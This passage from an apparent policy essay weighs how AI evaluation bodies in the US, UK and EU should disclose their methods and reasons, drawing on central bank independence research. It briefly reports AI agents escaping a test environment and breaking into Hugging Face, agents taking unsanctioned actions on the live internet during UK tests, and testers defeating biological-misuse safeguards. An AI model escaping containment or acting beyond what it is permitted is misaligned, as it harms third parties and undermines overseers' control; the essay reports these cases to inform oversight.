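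Secrecy could also defeat the framework's purpose. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they know so little about. The government would then get no early look at their models.

Protect Democracy contrasted the government's disclosures with those that followed an attack in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did. Other developers could use these reports to look for the same weakness in their own systems, but they could not find out whether the government's review tests for it. The comparison is imperfect, since a report on a past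 failure gives away less than a list of future tests. Still, OpenAI disclosed more about its failure than the government has about its review procedure, even though the company had a reputation to protect.

### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute publishes much more, though it has less to justify because it does not decide whether a company may release a model.

The institute's most complete disclosure is Inspect, its software for writing and running evaluations, which it made freely available in 2024. A test in Inspect has three main components: a dataset of test items, a "solver" that controls how the model works through them, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. The solver matters because a model may do much better if it can use tools or try again after a mistake. Another team can read the code, look for bugs and run its own tests in the same way, but it cannot repeat one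 of the institute's evaluations without the items and settings the institute used.

The institute also publishes findings about named models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart released joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Readers can compare these findings with what the developer said about the same model and ask the developer about any differences.

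The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines results from many models but does not name them. In one comparison, its testers needed about 40 times as much expert effort to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse as they had needed for a model released six months earlier. This is good evidence that developers can make their safeguards stronger. But without the names, customers cannot tell which model to avoid, and legislators cannot ask the company responsible what went wrong. Anonymity does keep the report from showing attackers which model is the easiest target, and it may encourage developers to keep granting access.

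The institute keeps its most sensitive test items private, including questions on chemistry and biology that could help someone build a weapon.

In August 2026, the institute disclosed a fault in its own procedure. It reported that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during its tests. These occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or attempts at a task. The actions were a finding about the models and also a failure of containment, because the test set-up let the agents act on real systems without the testers' approval.

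The institute gave the number of runs as well as the number of actions, so readers can work out that about 8% of the 122 runs were affected, which is much more useful than a report of "several incidents". The runs are too narrow a sample to estimate how often agents misbehave in other tests, but the finding gives other evaluators a reason to check their own internet controls. The institute published it even though doing so could have hurt its reputation.

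No statute requires the institute to publish any of this, and a minister could tell it to stop. In July 2026, the international network of government AI testers issued a best-practice document on what evaluators should report, but such guidance does not bind the network's members. An outsider who reads about one fault also cannot know how many others the institute has not disclosed.

### The European Union

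The EU's AI Act includes both a power to test and a duty to keep secrets. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has obtained from the developer are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the law. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

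When the Commission demands access to a model for testing, it must tell the developer its legal basis, purpose and reasons, as well as the deadline and the possible fines. Article 92 does not require the Commission to tell the public any of this, or to publish its method or findings.

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect confidential information. It covers trade secrets and source code, national security, classified material, legal proceedings, and the effectiveness of inspections and audits. An evaluator could rely on the protection for inspections and audits to keep test items secret. Officials must also delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Deletion protects companies from leaks, but it could make a decision harder to re-examine if a model that passed later causes harm.

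The Commission can still publish its own criteria, a general account of its procedure, or its reasons with the company's secrets removed. Members of the public can also request documents under the EU's general access rules. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A European court could therefore have to weigh the public's interest in an AI evaluation against a developer's interest in secrecy. The American exemptions for classified and confidential business information contain no such public-interest test.

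Article 92 also requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules on how evaluations work, including how it selects and involves independent experts. The Commission could use those rules to commit itself to publishing its methods, but the Act does not oblige it to.

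## The argument that unelected regulators must show their methods and reasons

People who want an AI regulator to publish its work usually say that it must be accountable. The argument from accountability to publication has four premises:

1. A body that binds others without standing for election must be accountable.
2. Accountability needs a forum that can judge the body's decisions.
3. If the outcomes of those decisions are slow to appear or hard to see, the forum can judge only the methods and reasons.
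4. The forum must include the public.

If all four premises are true, an AI regulator must publish its methods and reasons, except where publishing a particular item would do serious harm. If the forum can exclude the public, the regulator still has to show its full work to someone competent to criticise it, but can do so in private.

### Power without election

Voters can remove a failing government but not the head of an independent agency. In *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker (2018) warns that this can slowly erode trust in government as a whole unless the public widely understands the principles on which such agencies hold their power. Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, is not hostile to independent agencies, but he thinks governments create them too casually.

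*Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* argues that expertise is not a sufficient reason to insulate an agency from politics, because experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. It argues that the better reason is *credible commitment*. Politicians who promise low inflation are tempted to break the promise before an election, whereas an official with a secure job and a reputation to protect is more likely to keep it. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) explains the spread of European regulators in much the same way, adding that one legislature cannot bind the next. A government that had promised to block dangerous AI models might likewise be tempted to clear one to please a large employer or keep up with a foreign rival.

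Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints Tucker's seven conditions for insulating an agency from politics. One is that the public has reasonably stable preferences about the agency's purpose. Tucker notes that nobody seriously campaigns for more financial crises, but that environmental policy divides voters. By the same reasoning, a mandate to stop AI systems from helping amateurs make viruses might qualify. A mandate to weigh safety against economic growth probably would not, because Tucker also says that unelected officials should not make big choices about values or distribution.

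An AI regulator would have most trouble meeting the condition that its tools are confidently expected to work and that a community of experts exists outside it. AI evaluation is a young field with few experts outside the developers. This need not rule out independence. Money and Banking describes the Federal Reserve's tools for protecting financial stability as also still in development, yet calls the case for its independence compelling. But a regulator needs outside critics more when it cannot be sure its tests work.

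Judges are an obvious challenge to the premise that unelected power must be accountable, but they are accountable in a limited way. They bind people without standing for election, and in many countries nobody can punish them for an unpopular ruling, but they have to publish reasons and a higher court can overturn their decisions.

Accountability to an elected politician is also not enough to make an agency legitimate, as the legal scholar Bressman argues in response to those who rely on presidential control. If a president ordered an agency to clear a donor's AI model, the order would be arbitrary even though voters can remove the president.

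The premise has less force for bodies that only advise, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

### A forum that can judge

For Tucker, unelected regulators answer mainly to the elected legislature. It has to judge whether officials are using their powers well and, separately, whether to keep, amend or repeal the law that gave them those powers. A committee examining one clearance needs the regulator's reasons for it, but to decide whether the regulatory system is worth keeping, the committee needs the results of many decisions, including the mistakes.

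The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC lectures that professionals should account for their work to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence. In the excerpts published as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, she complains that British governments instead held schools and hospitals to targets chosen because they were easy to measure, which gave schools a reason to pick the exam board with the easiest papers. A legislature that judged an AI regulator by how many reviews it finished within 30 days would similarly encourage hasty reviews.

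Few legislators could assess a virology test themselves. Independent biologists could help, but only if they could see how the regulator ran the test. An oversight body's ability to judge a regulator therefore depends partly on what the regulator discloses.

The forum also needs some power to act on its judgement. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies keep a record of every consequential decision with a named person responsible for it. They warn, "If the record can change nothing, the name is decoration." The warning applies to regulators too. Members of the public who read a bad decision can complain to their representatives or sometimes go to court, but they cannot correct it themselves.

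### When outcomes come too late

Legislators who oversee bank supervision can see neither the supervisors' methods nor the outcomes. Supervisors have long insisted that they cannot publish what they know about a bank's condition. According to Tucker, legislators therefore cannot judge the supervisors' work until a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it inconsistent with democratic values.

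An AI regulator would resemble a bank supervisor more than a central bank setting interest rates. Anyone can compare inflation with the target, but much of an AI regulator's evidence would come from inside companies, and a serious mistake might become visible only after a disaster. Money and Banking argues that the Federal Reserve's work on financial stability is likewise harder to monitor than its monetary policy, partly because the law sets no numerical target for stability and partly because the information belongs to individual firms.

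The forum can judge more than methods and reasons. Near misses can expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt, and a second evaluator may get a different result from the same model. But a passed test is not itself a good outcome. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, cite the UK institute's own statement that evaluations cannot currently provide confident assurance that a system is safe.

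Judging reasons can also be fairer than judging results. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers of company decisions to ask whether the person responsible disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. Looking only at outcomes would encourage excessive caution, like that of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. A regulator would have a similar incentive if it were blamed for every harm from a model it cleared, but never for the benefits lost when it blocked one.

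Tucker also concludes from the difficulty of observing outcomes that an agency should not be insulated at all unless legislators can set it an objective and monitor whether it is met. On this view, disclosure cannot make up for a vague mandate. For financial stability, he suggests that politicians choose or approve a measurable substitute, the severity of the shock that the financial system should be able to withstand. For AI, the legislature could approve a limit on how much a model may increase a beginner's ability to plan a biological attack. The limit would still be a proxy for safety, and perhaps a poor one, but a committee could check the regulator's decisions against it, though only if the limit were public.

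### The legal duty to give reasons

American and European law already require many public bodies to explain their decisions. In a review of a book by the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, Christopher Walker notes that the US Supreme Court has long read the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, to require "reasoned decision making". Mashaw describes the right to reasons as an important feature of both US and EU administrative law.

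Deeks (2020) writes in *Secret Reason-Giving* that public reasons let people affected by a rule assess it and let higher courts evaluate a judge's work. Public reasons can also improve decisions and deter abuse. But regulators that must give reasons don't always have to publish them. The European Commission, for example, has to give only the developer its reasons for demanding access to a model.

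Mashaw thinks the usual justifications for giving reasons miss the most fundamental one, which is that it creates genuinely democratic government. He also believes that giving reasons shows respect, and in a passage that Kochan (2026) quotes, he writes that unreasoned authority treats a person as "a mere object of the law or political power". This is a strong objection to unexplained orders against individuals, but a weaker one when the recipient is a corporation. The people who would suffer if the regulator wrongly cleared a model may have the best claim to an explanation. But a clearance does not order them to do anything, so a duty owed only to the recipient of the decision would exclude them.

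Staszewski (2009), in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, argues that a policy is democratically legitimate to the extent that officials can support it with explanations that free and equal citizens with very different interests could reasonably accept. Officials would find it hard to meet this standard if citizens never heard their reasons. The standard still allows a regulator to withhold some material. Most citizens could accept, for example, that a test item must stay secret because its answer would help someone make a weapon.

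### Public and closed forums

More disclosure does not necessarily make people trust an institution more. O'Neill observed that British institutions published far more about themselves in the same years that people reported trusting them less. This is only weak evidence that transparency damages trust, and O'Neill doubts that trust really fell, because people who told pollsters they distrusted the police still called them in an emergency.

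Her argument about what people can do with information is stronger. She thinks deception, not secrecy, undermines trust, and that people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and check it. Large numbers of documents may not help them do either. An AI regulator could publish thousands of pages of test logs and teach most readers nothing. They would learn more from a short account of what it tested, who did the work and how sure they were.

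The case for including the public does not depend on publication increasing trust. If a regulator does careless work, publication should make people trust it less.

The most serious objection to including the public is that a closed forum might do the job better. A legislative committee, an inspector general (an official who audits a public body from within government) or a panel of experts with security clearance could privately examine the regulator's work, including test items, marking guides and chat logs that would be too dangerous to publish. Experts could also discuss technical judgements that are hard to explain to a general audience. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, distinguishes transparency aimed at other experts from transparency aimed at the public, and argues that the second intrudes more on expert judgement.

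Reasons given in secret can also constrain officials. Deeks argues that requiring officials to give reasons for classified decisions would be a "modest yet achievable" check on their power and would improve the decisions. An AI regulator that had to defend a split vote to a panel of virologists with security clearances might prepare more carefully than it would for a press conference.

The main reply is that closed forums can fail without outsiders noticing. Cleared experts may have worked for AI companies or hope to do so later, and an inspector general whom the president can dismiss has reason to be cautious. A competent, honest committee can still be badly informed, because it depends on officials to tell it what is happening. Deeks criticised one US administration for restricting in-person briefings to congressional committees, which gave the committees fewer chances to question officials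 about their reasons.

An American surveillance case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to correct such a failure. Critics alleged that the government had misled Congress about how much surveillance a section of the Patriot Act allowed. According to *Illegal Secrets*, a federal court ruled that the alleged bad faith was irrelevant to whether the government could keep its interpretation of the law secret. The court did not find that officials had misled anyone, but its ruling meant that critics could not use their suspicion to obtain the document containing that interpretation.

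Another possible remedy is more closed forums. *Secrecy Surrogates* suggests that technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies can help check secret national security work, because they have expertise and their own reasons to object. Technology companies would be a poor check on an AI regulator, since they include the firms it oversees. Foreign testing bodies look more promising. British evaluators reviewing an American test would not owe their jobs to the US government, although they might hesitate to criticise an ally whose models they want to test.

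Publication lets people the regulator did not choose criticise its work. A rival scientist, a journalist or a small developer can spot a problem that a carefully selected panel overlooked or preferred not to mention. Publication does not prevent capture or deception either, and most people will never read an evaluation report.

The two kinds of forum can work together. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies keep records that an outside supervisor reads in full and the public reads in summary. The summary would include who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The company could withhold other details if it stated why and for how long, but it could never hide that the record exists. An AI regulator could follow the same rule, but the current American framework has no such rule.

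The public therefore needs a place in the forum, but it does not need to judge every test item. It needs to see the regulator's criteria, findings and reasons. It also needs to know who the members of any closed forum are, what they saw and whether they objected, so that it can tell whether that forum is working.

Even if this limited role for the public is unnecessary, the regulator must still give a closed forum the complete record. That forum needs its own experts, the power to demand more documents and some way to act on what it finds. A committee that receives only an annual briefing and a summary would not be enough.

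### Notice, error and favouritism

People can also support disclosure for more specific reasons, which justify publishing different parts of the regulator's work.

One reason is fair notice, since a company cannot reliably comply with a rule it has not seen. *Secret Law* (2018) lists threats to individual liberty, democratic accountability and the separation of powers among the main objections to secret rules. Tucker's principles require an independent agency to publish how it plans to use its discretion. This supports publishing the criteria, including what evidence the regulator will accept, but not the test items. Similarly, a learner driver should know what the examiner will assess but need not know the route in advance.

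A regulator that gives notice privately, as the US government did when it briefed selected companies, can reach only the companies it knows about. It may not yet know about a start-up that is deciding whether to build a powerful model, and the start-up needs to know the rules before it spends the money.

One reason to publish procedures and data is that outsiders can then find errors. Tucker wants agencies to release data that lets outsiders check their forecasts afterwards, and to share their research on how well their tools work. A statistician reading the procedure might notice that a trial was too small. Data from past decisions might show that the regulator consistently underestimates what models can do. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) proposes a network of independent research institutes that would publish their processes and results and try to replicate companies'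 safety claims. These institutes could also check a regulator's claims if it published its procedures.

This argument mostly concerns experts, so a regulator could show its most sensitive procedures and data to cleared reviewers. But nobody knows in advance which outsider will find a mistake, so the regulator should publish what it safely can and use private review for the rest.

One argument for publishing a regulator's reasons and its contacts with industry is that this would deter favouritism. In May, Hatheway criticised a reported White House plan to have technology executives help design the government's vetting of AI models. She also noted that the government's testing centre described itself as industry's "primary point of contact". Neither fact proves that any company received special treatment. To detect such treatment, outsiders would have to compare cases and check, for example,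 whether the regulator accepted an argument from one developer that it had rejected from another.

Published reasons make this comparison possible, but a biased official can write a plausible justification. Outsiders could check it against a register of meetings, job offers and financial interests. Publishing individual votes would also help. Tucker favours committees in which each member has one vote, partly because open disagreement informs public debate and partly because members can stop one another from replacing the legislature's goals with their own. These disclosures might embarrass officials or reveal some commercial information, but they would rarely help anyone build a weapon or cheat on a safety test.

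### Whether independence raises the need for disclosure

One argument is that unelected regulators must disclose their methods and reasons to make up for the control that ministers and voters lose. Majone argues that governments should address the problem of democratic legitimacy by strengthening regulators' accountability rather than limiting their independence.

Disclosure may also make independent regulators more likely to keep their commitments. Tucker expects insulated officials to keep them because they care about their reputations, but this works only if other people can see whether they did.

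The opposite answer is that a regulator that takes no orders from ministers and no money from industry needs less scrutiny, because it has less reason to favour anyone. Nguyen thinks surveillance is most justified when the people under it are likely to be corrupt or biased, and least justified when they are skilled and well-meaning but their overseers are not. Disclosure can even weaken a regulator's independence. Publishing how each member voted, for instance, shows a president or a company whom to attack or win over. A testing body under a minister's control may need closer scrutiny, since the minister could quietly ask for a convenient result.

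Protection from politicians reduces the risk of political interference but does not prevent honest mistakes, overconfidence or excessive closeness to industry. A protected regulator therefore has a particular duty to disclose its methods, reasons and errors. For a body under political control, disclosing contacts with ministers matters more. Where politicians can overrule an agency, Tucker wants that power written into statute and each use of it disclosed to the legislature and the public.

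On balance, independence makes disclosure more necessary. The case for leaving an independent regulator alone depends on its staff being skilled and honest, and outsiders cannot know this without seeing some of their work.

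## What central bank studies found about independence and transparency

Central banks provide the largest body of evidence on what happens when governments hand power to unelected experts. Economists have scored more than 150 central banks for independence and more than 100 for transparency, and compared the scores with inflation. Independence probably helped to lower inflation in some countries, though economists still disagree about how much. The benefits of transparency look smaller and are hard to separate from the effects of other reforms that central banks went through at the same time.

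### Why governments give up control of inflation

A government can gain briefly from inflation that nobody expected. Workers have already agreed their wages, so when prices jump, firms can hire more cheaply in real terms and unemployment falls for a while. The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon worked out where this temptation leads in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1983). In a simple version of their model, the government chooses the inflation rate that makes its loss, L, as small as possible:

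L = π²/2 − b(π − πe)

Here π is actual inflation, πe is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, and b is what the government gains from each percentage point of unexpected inflation. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit from unexpected inflation.

By the time the government acts, it can no longer change what people expected. A little more inflation adds to the harm at the rate π and to the benefit at the rate b, so the government raises inflation until π = b. But people can work this out in advance, so they expect inflation of b and ask for wages to match. The country ends up with inflation of b and no extra jobs, because the inflation surprised no one.

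Suppose b is 4 and the government has promised zero inflation.

| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the government keeps it | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| People believe the promise and the government breaks it | 0% | 4% | −8 (a gain) |
| People don't believe the promise and the government breaks it | 4% | 4% | 8 |
| People don't believe the promise and the government keeps it | 4% | 0% | 16 |

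The government does better by breaking its promise of low inflation whether or not people believe it, so they have no reason to believe it. The worst outcome is keeping the promise when nobody believed it, because wages have already risen in anticipation of inflation and firms lay people off.

The government can reduce this loss by giving the decision to someone less tempted to raise inflation. If a central bank governor has a b of 1, people expect 1% inflation and get it, and the loss by the government's own measure falls from 8 to 0.5. A governor who cared only about prices would deliver zero inflation. Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 for a governor who cares more about inflation than the public does but still cares about jobs, because one who ignored jobs would do too little in a recession. Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, credits Rogoff's paper with encouraging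 both central bank reforms and attempts to measure independence.

Delegation works only if people believe the government will not take the decision back. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) opens with a children's story in which Frog and Toad try to stop eating cookies. They put the cookies in a box, tie it with string and place it on a high shelf, but Toad points out that they can still reach it by climbing a ladder.

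### Inflation under independent central banks

Cukierman and his co-authors scored how independent the law made central banks in up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They marked each law from 0 to 1 on 16 points, including how long the governor serves, who wins a dispute with the government, and how much the bank may lend to the state. Limits on lending carried half the weight. For the 1980s, West Germany had the highest score, 0.69, and Poland the lowest, 0.10.

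They then compared the scores with inflation, decade by decade. To stop a few hyperinflations from dominating the results, they divided inflation by one plus inflation, which turns a rate of 100% into 0.5. In the industrial countries, moving from the lowest possible score to the highest was associated with a fall of 0.06 on this scale, with a t-statistic of −2.54, so chance is an unlikely explanation. No country's law changed that much. The estimate implies that a more realistic difference, such as the one between Belgium, which scored 0.17, and West Germany, would lower annual inflation by about 3 percentage points. In the developing countries, the coefficient was 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

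Within the industrial countries, the result came from the limits on lending to the government. Cukierman and colleagues found no significant contribution from rules about appointing and dismissing the governor, making policy or setting the bank's objectives. These rules tend to occur together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Still, the finding suggests that American lawyers overemphasise protection from dismissal. Forbidding the specific favour that politicians want may protect an institution better than giving its head a secure job. For an AI regulator, the equivalent might be a law that forbids ministers to request a clearance, or forbids the regulator to grant one before it has finished its tests.

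*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) studied 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It found that politically controlled central banks were more likely to produce high and variable inflation, but found little evidence that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. This fits the Barro–Gordon model, in which a government loses nothing by giving up surprise inflation because it would not have benefited from trying it. Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence* reproduces the study's scatterplot for economics students, with inflation averaged over 1955 to 1988. The study cannot rule out many other explanations, because it covered only 16 countries and they differed in much more than their central banks.

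Later researchers had enough data to follow countries before and after they changed their laws. Romelli's index uses 42 criteria and covers 155 countries from 1923 to 2023. He counts 370 reforms, of which 279 increased independence and 91 reduced it. Since 2016 he finds 35 increases and only 7 reductions, even though politicians have criticised central banks more openly in recent years.

Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* (2025), used this index to study what happened after reforms between 1972 and 2023. After a large reform, excess money growth (growth in the money supply beyond growth in the economy, which can cause inflation) fell by about 2 to 3%, and the full effect took around ten years to appear. Credibility, measured by how close inflation came to the central bank's target, improved by about 1%. Another of their methods gives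 much larger effects, which they attribute to countries reforming more than once. When countries reversed a reform, money growth appeared to rise again, but only 15 countries had made a large reversal and the result was not statistically significant.

Jung and colleagues found that the link between central bank independence and inflation control came mainly from reforms made before 2001. They found significant effects in democracies but not in autocracies, and weak or no effects in countries whose central banks had an inflation target. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) overstated these findings when it reported that independent central banks are "consistently better at controlling inflation".

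The last result matters for an AI regulator because an inflation target is a form of transparency. A central bank that publishes a target and misses it has to explain why, whether or not the law protects its governor. Legal independence may therefore add less where the public can already check the bank's performance. Countries with inflation targets may also have had less room for improvement because their central banks were already fairly independent.

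### Disclosure inside the independence score

Eijffinger and de Haan, in *Central bank independence*, define independence as the absence of political influence on monetary policy. Romelli's index of independence is broader. One of its six equally weighted parts, "reporting and disclosure", gives a central bank credit if the law requires it to report regularly on its targets and publish audited accounts. A country can therefore raise its independence score by requiring its central bank to disclose more. Romelli includes these rules because earlier researchers had argued that accountability now accompanies independence.

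Protection from politicians may not explain all the results of a study that uses this index. Jung and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by testing the index's parts separately. Rules about who decides policy, clear objectives and limits on lending to the government contributed more than reporting did. The researchers also got similar results with Cukierman and his co-authors' index, which gives no credit for disclosure.

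This doesn't show that openness is useless, because the index records whether the law requires reports and accounts, not whether the bank explains its decisions or admits its mistakes. A bank could get the top score for disclosure while keeping its forecasts and votes secret.

### Independence in law and in practice

Argentina's central bank law gave the governor a four-year term. But by tradition, the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and from 1950 to 1989 governors served an average of about 13 months. Argentina's law scored above the median for independence, but the country had some of the highest inflation in the world.

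Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country changed its governor. In developing countries, this turnover predicted inflation much better than legal independence did. Their estimate implies that if a country with 10% inflation went from replacing its governor every five years to every two, inflation would rise to about 21%. They suggest that replacing the governor more often than about every four or five years is a warning sign, because the governor then serves for less time than a typical government.

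Low turnover is harder to interpret, because an obedient governor can also keep the job for decades. Iceland changed its governor once in 29 years and had the highest inflation of any industrial country in the sample.

The third measure came from a survey of specialists in 23 countries about how their central bank worked in practice, including who won arguments with the government and whether the bank kept to its lending limits. Their answers strongly predicted inflation in the 1980s, even after Cukierman and colleagues took the law and turnover into account. But the sample was small and not random, and respondents who knew that inflation was high may have concluded that the bank must be weak.

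The three measures were almost unrelated. In the industrial countries, the law correlated modestly with the specialists' answers, but elsewhere a country's law was a very poor guide to how its central bank operated. Using more recent data, Jung and colleagues found no link between turnover and either of their outcomes. They note that governors also leave for reasons such as retirement or illness. A researcher who relied on any one of these measures could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about a particular country.

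The same would be true of an AI regulator. A statute might guarantee its director a seven-year term, but outsiders would learn more from how long directors stayed, who won disputes with ministers, and whether the regulator ever refused a model that the government wanted released. They could learn this only if the regulator or the government published it. The American testing centre, which lost two directors in quick succession, would look weak on the turnover measure.

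### Whether independence was the cause

Even a reliable link between independence and low inflation would not prove that one caused the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* summarises the critics' first objection, that causation may run the other way. A country that already values economic stability may create an independent central bank for that reason.

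There is good evidence that inflation also affects central bank independence. Cukierman and colleagues found that high turnover of central bank governors in one decade predicted inflation in the next, but also that high inflation predicted turnover. They call this a vicious circle, in which inflation damages the bank's reputation, the government takes more control, and prices rise further. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in central bank design* found that governments also tend to reform central banks after high inflation or when they need a loan from the International Monetary Fund. Inflation often falls after a crisis anyway, so a reform made at the peak can look more successful than it was.

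Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that the financial sector's opposition to inflation explains both central bank independence and low inflation. Banks and other lenders dislike inflation because it reduces the real value of what borrowers owe them. Where the financial sector is politically powerful, it presses for low inflation and an independent central bank. Posen built an index of the sector's opposition to inflation and found that it predicted both, and that independence explained little about inflation once he controlled for this opposition. If he is right, a country that copied Germany's central bank law would not get Germany's inflation rate, because the country would still lack the political support behind the law.

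Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron raised a related doubt in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997). They compared 62 countries and found that central bank independence explained little of the difference in inflation once they controlled for other possible causes, such as openness to trade and the government's need for revenue. Researchers can disagree about which controls belong in such a comparison, but a result that disappears under reasonable controls is a weak basis for designing an institution.

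Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) argued in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* that central bank independence should have its largest effect in countries where constraints on politicians are neither very tight nor very weak. They reasoned that if a constitution already constrains politicians tightly, their policies are probably not very bad, so reform has little to fix. If politicians face almost no constraints, they can ignore the reform. Zimbabwe, for example, gave its central bank more autonomy in 1995 and made controlling inflation its only objective, but hyperinflation followed.

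The data covered 52 countries from 1972 to 2005. Across the whole sample, reform went with a fall of 0.036 on the same adjusted inflation scale, or about 4 percentage points at the sample's median inflation rate of 8%. The standard error was 0.034, so the true effect could easily have been zero. In countries with medium constraints on their rulers, the fall was about twice as large, at 0.071, but only marginally significant. Countries with strong constraints showed no sign of an effect. The results for countries with weak constraints were less clear, and in some tests they did not differ significantly from those for countries with medium constraints.

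Acemoglu and colleagues describe these results as correlations, not causal effects. Many governments made their central banks independent as part of a larger set of policies to reduce inflation. Argentina, for example, fixed its currency to the dollar shortly before its reform. In Bolivia and Chile, inflation was already falling before the reforms.

They also found signs of a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one tool use another. In countries with medium constraints on politicians, government spending rose after central bank reform. One estimate put the rise at about 1% of national income at first and 5% in the long run. In Colombia, President Ernesto Samper faced possible impeachment in the mid-1990s over drug money in his campaign. Observers claimed that he raised public spending to stay in power while the newly independent central bank was keeping money tight. The spending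 result is less robust than the inflation result, but the same problem could easily arise with AI. A government that could not tell the regulator to clear a model might exempt the model from review, or buy it for its own agencies before the review was finished.

Jung and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test whether independence causes lower inflation. They used central bank independence in neighbouring countries to predict when a government would reform, assuming that independence there encourages reform at home but does not otherwise affect domestic inflation. They conclude that their results support a causal interpretation. The assumption is plausible but not certain, because neighbours trade with one another and often take the same economic advice at the same time. The European Central Bank's blog post about the study, *Why central bank independence matters*, acknowledges that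 globalisation and a long period of economic calm lowered inflation in some countries whether or not their central banks were independent. Jung works for the European Central Bank, which has an interest in the conclusion, and this is a reason to check the study's methods but not to dismiss them.

Together, the studies make it likely that central bank independence lowered inflation in some democracies that started with a serious inflation problem, particularly before 2001. They provide much weaker evidence that independence lowers inflation everywhere, or that passing a law to grant it is enough.

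### What the transparency studies found

In the Barro–Gordon model, secrecy can protect a central bank that breaks its promises. Suppose the bank aims for 2% inflation and gets 4%. People cannot tell whether oil prices rose unexpectedly or the bank deliberately let inflation rise to help the government. If the bank publishes its forecast and reasons in advance, people can better judge which explanation is right, and a bank that cheats is more likely to lose its reputation. Transparency should make the bank more careful and its promises more believable.

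To test such ideas, economists needed a way to measure openness. Eijffinger and Geraats created an index with 15 items, three for each of their five kinds of transparency. Each item is scored zero, a half or one, so the maximum is 15. They applied the index to nine major central banks and found that the most open were those of New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom, all of which had adopted inflation targets.

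The index made comparison possible, but it weights all 15 items equally. A bank gets one point for a numerical target and one for publishing individual votes, although the target is probably much more useful to the public for judging whether the bank is doing its job. The index also covers only whether a document exists and doesn't measure whether people can understand it.

Nergiz Dincer and Barry Eichengreen extended the approach to more than 100 central banks in *Central Bank Transparency and Independence* (2014), using data from 1998 to 2010. Most of the banks became more open over that period. Both transparency and independence were associated with less variable inflation, which makes it easier for households and firms to plan. In an earlier study, they had described transparency's effects on the variability of inflation and output as favourable but relatively weak. Their later update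 with Geraats, *Trends in Monetary Policy Transparency* (2022), extended the data to 2019 and found that central banks had continued to become more open. The update measures how much central banks disclose, so it cannot show on its own that disclosure helped.

The effects of transparency are even harder to establish than those of independence. Jung and colleagues note that many of the reforms that began in the 1990s increased both at once, and that some countries adopted an inflation target in the same period. More open central banks also tend to be in countries with stronger political institutions. If inflation then becomes steadier, any of these factors could be the cause, and researchers have few countries to study that changed only one.

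*Optimal Central Bank Transparency* (2010), by Carin van der Cruijsen, Sylvester Eijffinger and Lex Hoogduin, argues that disclosure helps people forecast inflation only up to a point. Beyond that point, people may become confused by the quantity of material or worry too much about how uncertain the bank's forecasts are. They then rely more on past inflation when they set prices and wages, which makes a rise in inflation last longer. Using data on 100 central banks, the three economists found that inflation was least persistent at an intermediate level of transparency. They concluded that some central banks would benefit from more openness, while others might already have reached the limit.

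This result is a reason to doubt that more disclosure is always better, but it doesn't support secrecy in general. It is based on a total score, so it cannot show which disclosures to drop. It also covers only how long inflation lasts, and a legislature might reasonably accept slightly more persistent inflation to know how unelected officials voted. Other researchers have studied how the institutions work internally, for example how the Federal Reserve's deliberations changed once officials knew that the public would read them.

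### Whether an AI regulator faces the same temptation

An AI regulator could face a similar conflict between what it promises and what it later wants to do. Suppose it announces that it will refuse any model above a set level of risk, and a developer then spends a billion dollars on a model that turns out to be just above the limit. The money can't be recovered, a foreign rival is about to release something similar, and the developer's employees and investors are lobbying for approval. Refusal would cause immediate and visible losses, while the harm it prevents might never have happened. If developers expect the regulator to give way, they have less reason to pay for safeguards.

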